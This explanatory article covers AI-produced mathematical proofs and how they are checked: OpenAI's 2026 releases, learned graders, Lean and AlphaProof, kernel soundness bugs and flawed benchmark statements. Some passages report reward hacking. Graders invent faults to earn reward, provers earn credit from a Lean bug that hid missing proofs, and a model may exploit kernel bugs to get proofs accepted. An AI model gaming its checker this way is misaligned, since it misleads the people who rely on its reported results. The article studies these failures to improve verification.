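OpenAI also released Lean proofs of many results and warned that some of the others could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). A company representative said that about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. Lean checked only the formalised part of the release. Kang and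 Kim describe the release as a loop in which Lean checks every candidate, though they also note that OpenAI had not formalised everything.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi points out.

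A wrong sign can also invalidate a much simpler calculation. Someone who rewrites x² − 4x + 3 as (x − 2)² + 1 will conclude that it is positive for every x, because a square is never negative. The correct form is (x − 2)² − 1, which equals −1 at x = 2. Any later result that relied on the expression being positive would also be unproved.

OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating a citation. According to Fakti, OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's November article credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals. That article still gives the number of withdrawals as three. Citing The Conversation, it also reports that OpenAI had corrected other papers whose errors invalidated their conclusions, which may include some of the fourteen.

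A theorem can be true even if its proof is invalid. Some of the manuscripts may have stated true theorems before they were repaired, and someone may still prove the withdrawn theorems.

### What the corrections say about the error rate

The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, and the seventeen are 2.4%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share with a serious error. The seventeen include repairs of very different importance, the three withdrawals all result from one mistake, and the number of known errors depends on how thoroughly people have looked. If readers had fully checked a random twentieth of the collection and found three manuscripts with serious errors, a reasonable estimate for the whole collection would be about sixty.

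Thezvi argues that the model's proofs must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more. The lack of further withdrawals by late November somewhat supports this argument, but the argument holds only if many people are reading the proofs closely. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He expected acceptance by mathematicians to take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

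Sutherland is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 results, which leaves about 216 without a Lean proof. Errors in reasoning should be concentrated in those 216, so dividing their number by all 722 manuscripts may understate the problem.

Specialists could get a better estimate by checking every step of, say, 60 unformalised manuscripts drawn at random. If they found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such manuscripts contain one, assuming they had missed nothing.

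Even that would not tell a user how far to trust the model on a new problem. The release contains about one family for every eleven problems attempted. On the others, the model may have reported failure, written a flawed proof that OpenAI filtered out, or proved something too minor to publish. A model that usually reports failure is much safer to rely on than one that writes thousands of plausible but invalid proofs. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

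An independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their mathematical results, Business Standard reports. OpenAI gave an average computing cost but no figures for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claims about single prompts as unverified until others can run the model and replicate its results. His doubt is about how the model produced the proofs, and a specialist can check a published proof without knowing the prompt or having access to the model.

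Outsiders cannot yet read the proof behind another of OpenAI's claims. On 26 October the company said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists will not release it until they are convinced it is correct. Until then, outsiders can judge the claim only by the model's record and what the committee says.

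### Learned graders

Experts take a long time to check hundreds of proofs, so developers also train language models to grade them. Such a grader receives a problem and a proposed proof, sometimes with a marking scheme, and returns a score and usually a list of faults.

Early results were poor. Petrov and colleagues had two language models mark the attempts at the USA Olympiad. Both gave much higher marks than the human experts did, in the worst case about twenty times as high.

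Later graders were trained to assess proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored 0, ½ or 1, rewarding it for listing each proof's faults and matching the experts' score. Such a grader can earn its reward by giving the right score while inventing the faults, so the researchers trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real. They then used the first grader's scores to train a model that writes proofs, and rewarded it for assessing its own work accurately. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates.

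An imperfect grader can still be useful. Suppose that 800 of a model's 1,000 proofs are valid, and that a grader accepts 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. It will accept 720 valid proofs and 20 invalid ones, so a reader's confidence in a proof should rise from 80% to about 97% once the grader accepts it. If the problems were harder and only 100 of the 1,000 proofs were valid, the same grader would accept 90 valid proofs and 90 invalid ones, so only half of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

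A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first case, an independent grader with the same error rates would let through only about 2 of the 20 invalid proofs. But if it was trained on similar data and tended to miss the same errors, it might let through all 20. Agreement between two graders is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless someone has measured how often they fail on the same proofs.

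A grader that sometimes accepts invalid proofs is more likely to accept one when a model can try repeatedly. If a model makes 50 attempts to prove a false statement, and each invalid proof has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that the grader accepts at least one is 99.5%. Training a proof writer on a grader's scores can have the same effect, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts, including proofs with mistakes the grader overlooks. A sound checker would reject every attempt to prove a false statement, however many the model made.

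Kang and Kim's result that every "yes" is correct, however poor the proposer, requires a checker that never accepts an invalid proof, so it doesn't carry over to a system with a learned grader. No test score can establish that a learned grader meets this requirement, because that is a universal claim covering every text anyone could submit.

Human referees also sometimes accept invalid proofs, as the many flawed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture show. A good grader can help them by marking the line that contains a possible error. If the error is real, the referee can confirm it by reading that line and the steps it depends on, but when the grader finds no error, the referee still has to read the whole proof.

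## Combining a learned system with an exact checker

Unlike a learned grader, a program that checks proofs by fixed rules can reject every invalid proof, even when the proofs come from an unreliable network.

### Proposing and checking

The arrangement has four steps:

1. Someone states the claim in a formal language.
2. The learned proposer suggests a proof or a witness.
3. A separate program, the *checker*, tests the suggestion by fixed rules and accepts or rejects it.
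4. After a rejection, the proposer tries again, often with the checker's error message to help it. After an acceptance, the system outputs the claim and its certificate. If time runs out first, it outputs no verdict.

Suppose that a fraction q of the proposer's suggestions are valid, and that the checker accepts a fraction a of the valid ones and a fraction f of the invalid ones. The share of accepted suggestions that are valid is then

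qa / (qa + (1 − q)f).

For the imperfect grader in the earlier example, f was 0.1, so this share depended heavily on q. But if f is 0, the share is 1 for every q above 0. An accepted proof is then equally trustworthy whether the proposer is right once in a million attempts or every time.

The proposer's error rate still affects how long the search takes. If each attempt independently has probability q of producing a valid proof, and the checker accepts every valid proof, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. For a false claim q is 0, so the search never succeeds. But the search can also run out of time on a true claim, so running out of time does not justify a "no", as Kang and Kim's Proposer Independence proposition showed.

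All this assumes that the checker has no bugs and that the formal statement means what its author intended.

### Refuting a formula by resolution

The earlier formula with four clauses shows how little a checker needs to do:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y).

The *resolution rule* combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation. From (A or x) and (B or not x), it derives (A or B). If x is false, the first clause requires A, and if x is true, the second requires B, so (A or B) holds in either case. Applying the rule three times refutes the formula.

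| Step | Clauses combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x or y), (x or not y) | x |
| 2 | (not x or y), (not x or not y) | not x |
| 3 | x, not x | the empty clause |

The empty clause contains no literals, so no assignment can satisfy it. Any assignment that satisfied the original four clauses would also satisfy every clause derived from them, including the empty clause, so no assignment satisfies all four.

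A program checks the refutation by confirming that both clauses in each step are already available and that the rule gives the stated result. If a proposer claimed to derive y from (x or y) and (not x or not y), the program would reject the step, because removing x leaves (y or not y), which is true whatever y is.

### NeuRes

Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, trained a network called NeuRes to choose resolution steps. Like NeuroSAT, it passes messages between nodes that represent literals and clauses. It then looks for both kinds of certificate at once:

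- It scores every pair of clauses that the rule can combine. An ordinary program resolves the pair with the highest score and adds the result to the graph as a new clause.
- It suggests a value for every variable, and a program tests whether this assignment satisfies the formula.

The run ends when NeuRes derives the empty clause, finds a satisfying assignment or reaches its limit.

Chen and Yang had seen NeuroSAT's fixed graph as a weakness, but the graph in NeuRes grows at every step. This helps only if the network also updates its vectors for the existing clauses. In a test on unsatisfiable formulas, NeuRes refuted 95% when it updated these vectors, but only 25% when the original clauses kept their initial vectors.

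The main training set had 8,000 unsatisfiable formulas with refutations from a conventional solver and 8,000 satisfiable formulas with satisfying assignments, far fewer formulas than NeuroSAT had used. In a separate experiment on refutations, whenever NeuRes found a refutation shorter than the solver's, the new one replaced the solver's in the training data. This reduced the total number of steps in the training refutations by 32%. The replacements could not introduce errors, because a program had carried out every step by the resolution rule.

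On new formulas with 40 variables, the results were as follows.

| System | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRes, with a certificate | 96.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| NeuRes, verdict only | 84.3% | 99.2% | 91.7% |
| NeuroSAT, verdict only | 73% | 96% | 85% |

The middle row shows results for a small classifier that Ghanem and colleagues trained on NeuRes's vectors to output a verdict without a certificate. NeuRes settled more formulas with certificates than this classifier judged correctly without them. In the first row, the missing 1.8% are formulas on which NeuRes reached no verdict, whereas the failures in the other two rows are wrong verdicts. Even on the two earlier formulas that message passing cannot tell apart, NeuRes cannot give a wrong verdict, because the empty clause follows from only one of them.

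When the program resolved the five best pairs at each step instead of one, NeuRes settled every test formula, with refutations about half as long as the solver's. But the tests limited NeuRes to four times the number of steps in the solver's refutation, which is unknown for a formula that nobody has solved. Ghanem and colleagues also say that NeuRes cannot compete with industrial solvers. Because NeuRes works by resolution, Haken's theorem rules out short refutations of pigeonhole formulas with many holes.

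Conventional solvers also need checking, since they are complicated programs with a history of bugs. The annual solver competition has partly required certificates of unsatisfiability since 2013. Solvers usually write these certificates in a format called DRAT, which lists the clauses the solver derived but not the steps that led to them. For the four-clause formula, the file could contain just x and the empty clause. To confirm x, the checker assumes that x is false. The clause (x or y) then forces y to be true, and (x or not y) forces it to be false, so x must be true. With x added, the last two clauses force the same contradiction, which confirms the empty clause. DRAT files are compact, but checking one can take longer than solving the formula.

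### How Lean represents a proof

Resolution on its own deals with formulas with finitely many true-or-false variables. Proof assistants such as Lean can express most of mathematics. In Lean, a statement is a *type* that specifies what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type, called a *proof term*.

One example comes from Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The theorem's proof is therefore a function that swaps the two members of a pair:

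`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

Here `hp` is a proof of P and `hq` is a proof of Q.

A proof about every whole number is also a function that takes any number and returns a proof of the statement for that number. For example, a proof that 4k is even for every k takes k and returns the number 2k, together with a derivation of 4k = 2 × 2k. Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the program that checks proof terms, checks the function's definition once and confirms that the result has the right type for any k. This finite check covers infinitely many cases without trying the function on 1, 2, 3 and so on.

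Users rarely write proof terms by hand. They normally use *tactics*, small programs that build the term for them, and after each tactic Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals. A tactic is also a proposer, because the kernel checks the term it builds. A bug in the tactic should therefore lead to a rejection instead of a false theorem.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described by Hubert and colleagues, treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. A position consists of the known facts and remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. The player loses one point per move, so shorter proofs score higher.

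A network with 3 billion parameters reads the position and returns a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many moves remain. It guides a search adapted from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go:

1. The search starts from the theorem and follows promising tactics to a position it has not explored.
2. The network suggests several tactics for that position. Lean tries them and rejects any that are invalid.
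3. The network's estimate of the moves remaining updates the scores of the positions on the path, which affects where the search goes next.

If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search must prove them all. It scores the position by the longest branch, so it concentrates on whichever part looks hardest.

During the search, the software uses temporary axioms to fill gaps and to switch from proving a statement to disproving it. One of these axioms would allow a proof of any statement, so when the search ends, Lean checks the complete proof again, and a separate command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

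#### Training on proofs that Lean has checked

The network first trained on about 300 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate tactics from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs written by people.

The main stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. This required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of these statements were mistranslated. Before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translation system produced a correct Lean statement for only 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems.

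AlphaProof could practise even on a mistranslated problem, because the translation was still a precise statement that it could try to prove or disprove. The training system chose at random which to attempt each time. The training data included only proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified, so the network could not learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

AlphaProof can also train while it attempts a difficult problem. A language model and an ordinary program produce hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler and more general versions, for AlphaProof to practise on. Hubert and colleagues measured how extra computing affected its results on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the undergraduate Putnam contest. Both sets were kept out of training. They measured computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

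| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems proved | Putnam problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra computing increased the number of proofs found but did not make them more trustworthy, because a proof found in two minutes had to pass the same check as one found after 500 TPU days.

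For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. For these, Gemini generated hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest. It solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal.

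### Formal provers in 2026

The benchmark *PutnamBench* contains 672 Putnam problems that people have translated into Lean. In 2024, according to a presentation of the benchmark, no method its creators tested could solve more than 1% of the problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system had solved all 672 by 25 August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. The company corrected 28 formal statements that did not match the original problems, and raised the spending limit for unsolved problems until every problem was solved.

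Aleph Prover called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on one problem. These counts show how heavily the system relies on the checker while searching, but they are not counts of failed proofs, because a call may test only part of an argument.

General-purpose language models now do as well as specialised provers on some tests. In January 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) described a system that used Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, without special training, to solve all twelve problems from the previous month's Putnam exam in Lean. In June, *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported leading results from a similar combination of general-purpose models, software tools and repeated attempts.

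Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, runs a benchmark called ProofBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. Models can search Mathlib and run code, and a solution counts only if Lean accepts the proof. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) gives these scores for 29 October 2026:

| System | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Aleph Prover | 100% |
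| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5 | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about six minutes and 56 cents per problem. ProofBench can no longer separate the best systems.

Lean runs a public leaderboard based on harder theorems, many of them from research. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By autumn, Axiom Math's prover led with 264, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the organisers add new problems. Axiom's prover has proved, for example, that repeating patterns in the plane have exactly 17 types of symmetry, which includes the claim that an eighteenth type is impossible.

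The leaderboard's organisers prefer theorems that already have a published proof in ordinary mathematical language. A high score therefore shows that a system can turn difficult mathematics into Lean proofs, but is weaker evidence that it can discover new arguments. OpenAI's October manuscripts, some of which have Lean proofs, are more relevant to whether systems can discover new arguments.

### Proving that a physical system settles down

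Engineers often want to know whether a machine will settle down after a disturbance. Simulations cover only the starting conditions that someone has tried, but a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 can cover every possible starting condition.

A weight on a spring with friction has a displacement x from its resting position and a velocity v. In suitable units, x changes at rate v, and v changes at rate −x − v. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each combination of x and v a value that is zero when both are zero and positive otherwise, and that always falls over time while either is nonzero. If V also grows without limit as x or v becomes large, the weight must approach rest from any starting position and velocity.

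The first function to try is x² + v², which is twice the system's energy. Its rate of change is

2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v².

This is never positive, but it is zero whenever v is zero. At x = 1 and v = 0, for example, the weight is away from its rest position and the value is not falling, so the candidate fails. Testing random points would almost certainly miss this, because a randomly chosen velocity is almost never exactly zero.

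A better candidate is V = x² + xv + v². Its rate of change is

(2x + v)v + (x + 2v)(−x − v) = −(x² + xv + v²) = −V.

V can also be written as (x + v/2)² + ¾v², which is positive except at rest. V therefore falls everywhere else, which proves that the spring always settles. The first candidate's failure showed only that the function could not prove this, not that the spring might keep moving.

#### Learning from violations

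A neural network can serve as V. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used this approach in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). Their method also adjusts the *controller*, the rule that steers the machine, but the part that finds V works as follows:

1. Training adjusts the network to satisfy Lyapunov's conditions at a sample of points.
2. A solver searches a whole region for a point where the network violates them.
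3. If the solver finds one, the point becomes new training data and the process repeats.
4. If the solver proves that the region contains no violation, the network is a valid Lyapunov function there.

For the spring, the violation at x = 1 and v = 0 would become a training example. The solver acts as the teacher in Angluin's equivalence queries. The network learns from finitely many points, but the guarantee comes from the solver, which must bound the network's outputs across the whole region. In practice, the search leaves out a small area around the resting state, where the values are too close to zero for the solver to handle reliably.

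A network can also write V as a formula. Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat trained a transformer to do this in *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024). To get many solved examples without solving each system from scratch, they created most of their training data backwards, choosing V first and then building a system to match it. For example, V = x² + v² is a Lyapunov function for any system in which x changes at rate −x + cv and v changes at rate −v − cx, because the terms with c cancel and V changes at rate −2V.

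The transformer outperformed conventional solvers on systems described by polynomials, and also found functions for some other systems. It succeeded on only about one random system in ten, but a function that a sound checker has confirmed is valid however often the model fails on other systems. Training systems built backwards differ from those people want to solve, and adding a small number of examples produced by conventional solvers greatly improved the results.

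In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (2025), Haohan Zou and colleagues train a transformer without solved examples. For each system, an untrained transformer proposes formulas, a numerical search looks for points where they violate the Lyapunov conditions, and the results guide further training. A formal verifier then checks the final formula. The method has worked on systems with up to ten variables, but the functions it finds are valid only in a region around the resting state.

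These proofs concern a system's equations. Whether a real spring obeys those equations is a matter for measurement.

### What establishes the result

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes modern provers as a combination of a "statistical proposer" and a "deductive verifier". It also says that a machine has proved a sentence when it has produced a derivation of it in a formal system. By that definition, a network that writes a valid formal proof has proved the theorem even before Lean checks it.

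But the definition would also cover a program that prints every possible string of symbols. For any provable theorem, that program would eventually print a proof, along with a vast amount of nonsense. Nobody could learn the theorem from its output without a way to recognise the proof.

AlphaProof's network makes it possible to find a proof within a reasonable time, while the proof and Lean's check of it establish the theorem. Lean's acceptance would support the theorem equally well if a random process had printed the same proof, but would provide no support if Lean accepted proofs at random, however capable the network.

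### Finding proofs of new statements

The proposer still has to generalise, because it must find proofs of statements that were not in its training data. If it fails, a sound checker will reject any invalid proof, but the statement remains unproved. For example, AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Success on new statements can only be measured by testing, so the usual limits of testing apply. Even if ProofBench's problems were a random sample, a score of 100 out of 100 would rule out only failure rates above about 3% on similar problems. Aleph Prover's perfect score on PutnamBench is harder to interpret, because the exams and many solutions have been public for years.

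A new exam is a better test. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest in December 2025 and the other four over the following days. It took 110 minutes to solve the first problem, with a Lean proof of 652 lines.

Generalisation can also be uneven. With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed set of mathematical concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. Lean can check a proof that uses a new definition, but a person or a learned system has to think of the definition first.

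## What a machine-checked proof still leaves to trust

People who rely on a sound checker do not have to trust the network that wrote a proof, but they still have to trust the checker and the formal statement. Lean's acceptance of a proof establishes the truth that somebody had in mind only if four conditions hold:

- The kernel applies its rules correctly.
- The proof has no gaps and relies only on axioms that its readers accept.
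- The axioms and rules are *consistent*, meaning that no contradiction follows from them.
- The formal statement, together with every definition it uses, means what its author intended.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The *Collatz conjecture* concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly to 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

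On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent kernel and the main external checker for Lean proofs. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, later published an account, much of which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The disproof did not look absurd, since the conjecture might be false. But on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof, so the fault had to be in the checker. A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction.

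De Moura's team pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day. The kernel had skipped a check on one part of certain complicated type definitions. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because the software that processes it before it reaches the kernel checks that part. The disproof bypassed this software by sending a definition directly to the kernel.

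Nanoda did not have this bug, but an older version had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the latest version had fixed. The disproof contained an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted, in the place that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

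A second kernel, like a second learned grader, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as Lean's own kernel because that part of its code was ported from Lean's. Even two kernels with unrelated bugs offer little protection against a proof that a person or a model has tailored to exploit both.

### Other soundness bugs that summer

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Lean released a fix for another soundness bug on 22 July, six days before the Collatz fix. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting it requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted.

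Lean's developers recommend a separate tool called *comparator* for proofs from untrusted sources. Hulin's bug does not affect comparator, but the Collatz bug does, as the developers acknowledge in the notes published with the second fix. Further notes from Lean describe at least two more soundness bugs in the kernel. Nanoda also accepted a bogus proof based on one of them, although the developers believe lean4lean does not have that bug.

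Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including the long-established Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. Lean's developers had already set up a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, according to slides from Lean. After the Collatz case, they promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels.

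AI models helped to find both of the July bugs. Each discovery led to a repair, so in the long run such searches should make the kernel more reliable. But until a bug is repaired, a model trained to get proofs accepted may also find it and exploit it.

### Placeholders and extra axioms

Even a bug-free kernel can accept a proof that establishes nothing. Lean users can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean then treats the statement as proved but displays a warning. Users can also add their own axioms, and anyone who adds P as an axiom can then prove P by citing it.

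*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying the blue marks of a successful check beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploits a mistake in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. It depends on an additional axiom that trusts the results of compiled code, so anyone who lists its axioms can see that something is wrong.

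Learned provers have benefited from bugs in proof-checking software. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug allowed one tactic to report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem, and also suppressed the warning about `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traced at least three proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, to this bug. One was for a miniF2F problem and two were for PutnamBench problems. This can happen without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning can reward proofs that exploit bugs in the checking software, just as it can reward proofs that exploit a learned grader's mistakes.

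### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also audited the formal statements. Their automatic checks of the roughly 10,000 problems in five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a certificate that the statement was defective, such as a counterexample or a proof that its assumptions could never all hold. The rest are warnings, some of them false alarms, and the same defect can appear in several variants of a benchmark, so the counts do not give an error rate.

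Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean's standard functions return a value for every input, including those for which mathematicians leave the result undefined. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 and 2 ÷ 0 are both 0. The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n, which holds on paper for every natural number n, fails in Lean at n = 0, because 0 − 1 is 0 and adding 1 gives 1. A translator who copies a formula symbol by symbol can therefore change its meaning without noticing.

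One problem in the benchmark CombiBench involves a sequence whose smallest period, the number of places after which it repeats, is N. An early translation of the problem into Lean ruled out every number below N as a period, including 0. Every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0 places, so no sequence could meet the condition. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem had a trivial proof, which Lean correctly accepted even though it proved nothing about the original problem.

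Errors can also make a problem impossible to solve, so benchmark scores can be too low as well as too high. One problem in ProverBench concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, with u standing for y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the benchmark swaps x and u. For x = 1 and y = 4, u is 2 and the correct formula holds with n = 1. The benchmark's version fails because 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3.

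The largest dispute of this kind concerned a Meta project in the spring of 2026. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) recount in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Lean users then read some of it. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at a book on algebraic geometry and concluded the project had proved only what the Mathlib library already contained. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

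Some safeguards are now stricter. Comparator allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids tactics that rely on compiled code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that testers also use patched versions of Lean and inspect the list of axioms, and that developers apply the strictest checks when they reward a model during training. These measures deal with placeholders, extra axioms and known bugs, but somebody still has to read a statement to find out whether it means what it should.

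### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The *Navier–Stokes equations* describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. In A and B the motion always stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that narrows and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. OpenAI had assigned the four versions to separate groups of agents, copies of the model that work independently and exchange messages. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached its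 result about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, took another 17 hours to produce a Lean formalisation that passed the check. OpenAI published the 166-page paper and the Lean code, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

Most of the early confidence in the result came from Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in it. The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said the paper was not written for humans. The physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he did not think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". The Irish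 Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reports that several research groups were still working through the paper and the code in mid-October.

Even a correct proof of C leaves open whether a fluid with no outside force always moves smoothly, because C and D permit such a force and A and B do not. Lean cannot determine which version of a problem mathematicians should care about. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole".

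### The paper and the Lean code contain different proofs

OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the two do not match. Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns N⁻¹, an operation that undoes a certain kind of differentiation. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by a function F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions of the estimate are

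paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper needs four additional derivatives of F and the Lean theorem needs five. Since ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ can be much larger than ‖F‖ₘ₊₄, the Lean estimate is weaker and does not establish the one in the paper.

The difference comes from the two proofs. Both break F into waves and must show that an infinite sum over a two-dimensional grid is finite. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/r³, where r is the distance from the centre of the grid. The number of grid points at distance about r grows in proportion to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. With five, the terms shrink like 1/r⁴, so the sum converges faster. The mismatch is therefore not a sign of a mistake in either version.

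An estimate of the fluid's pressure differs more between the paper and the Lean version. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's version lacks, and it does not imply the paper's version. The Lean proof also takes a different route that avoids a theorem the paper cites.

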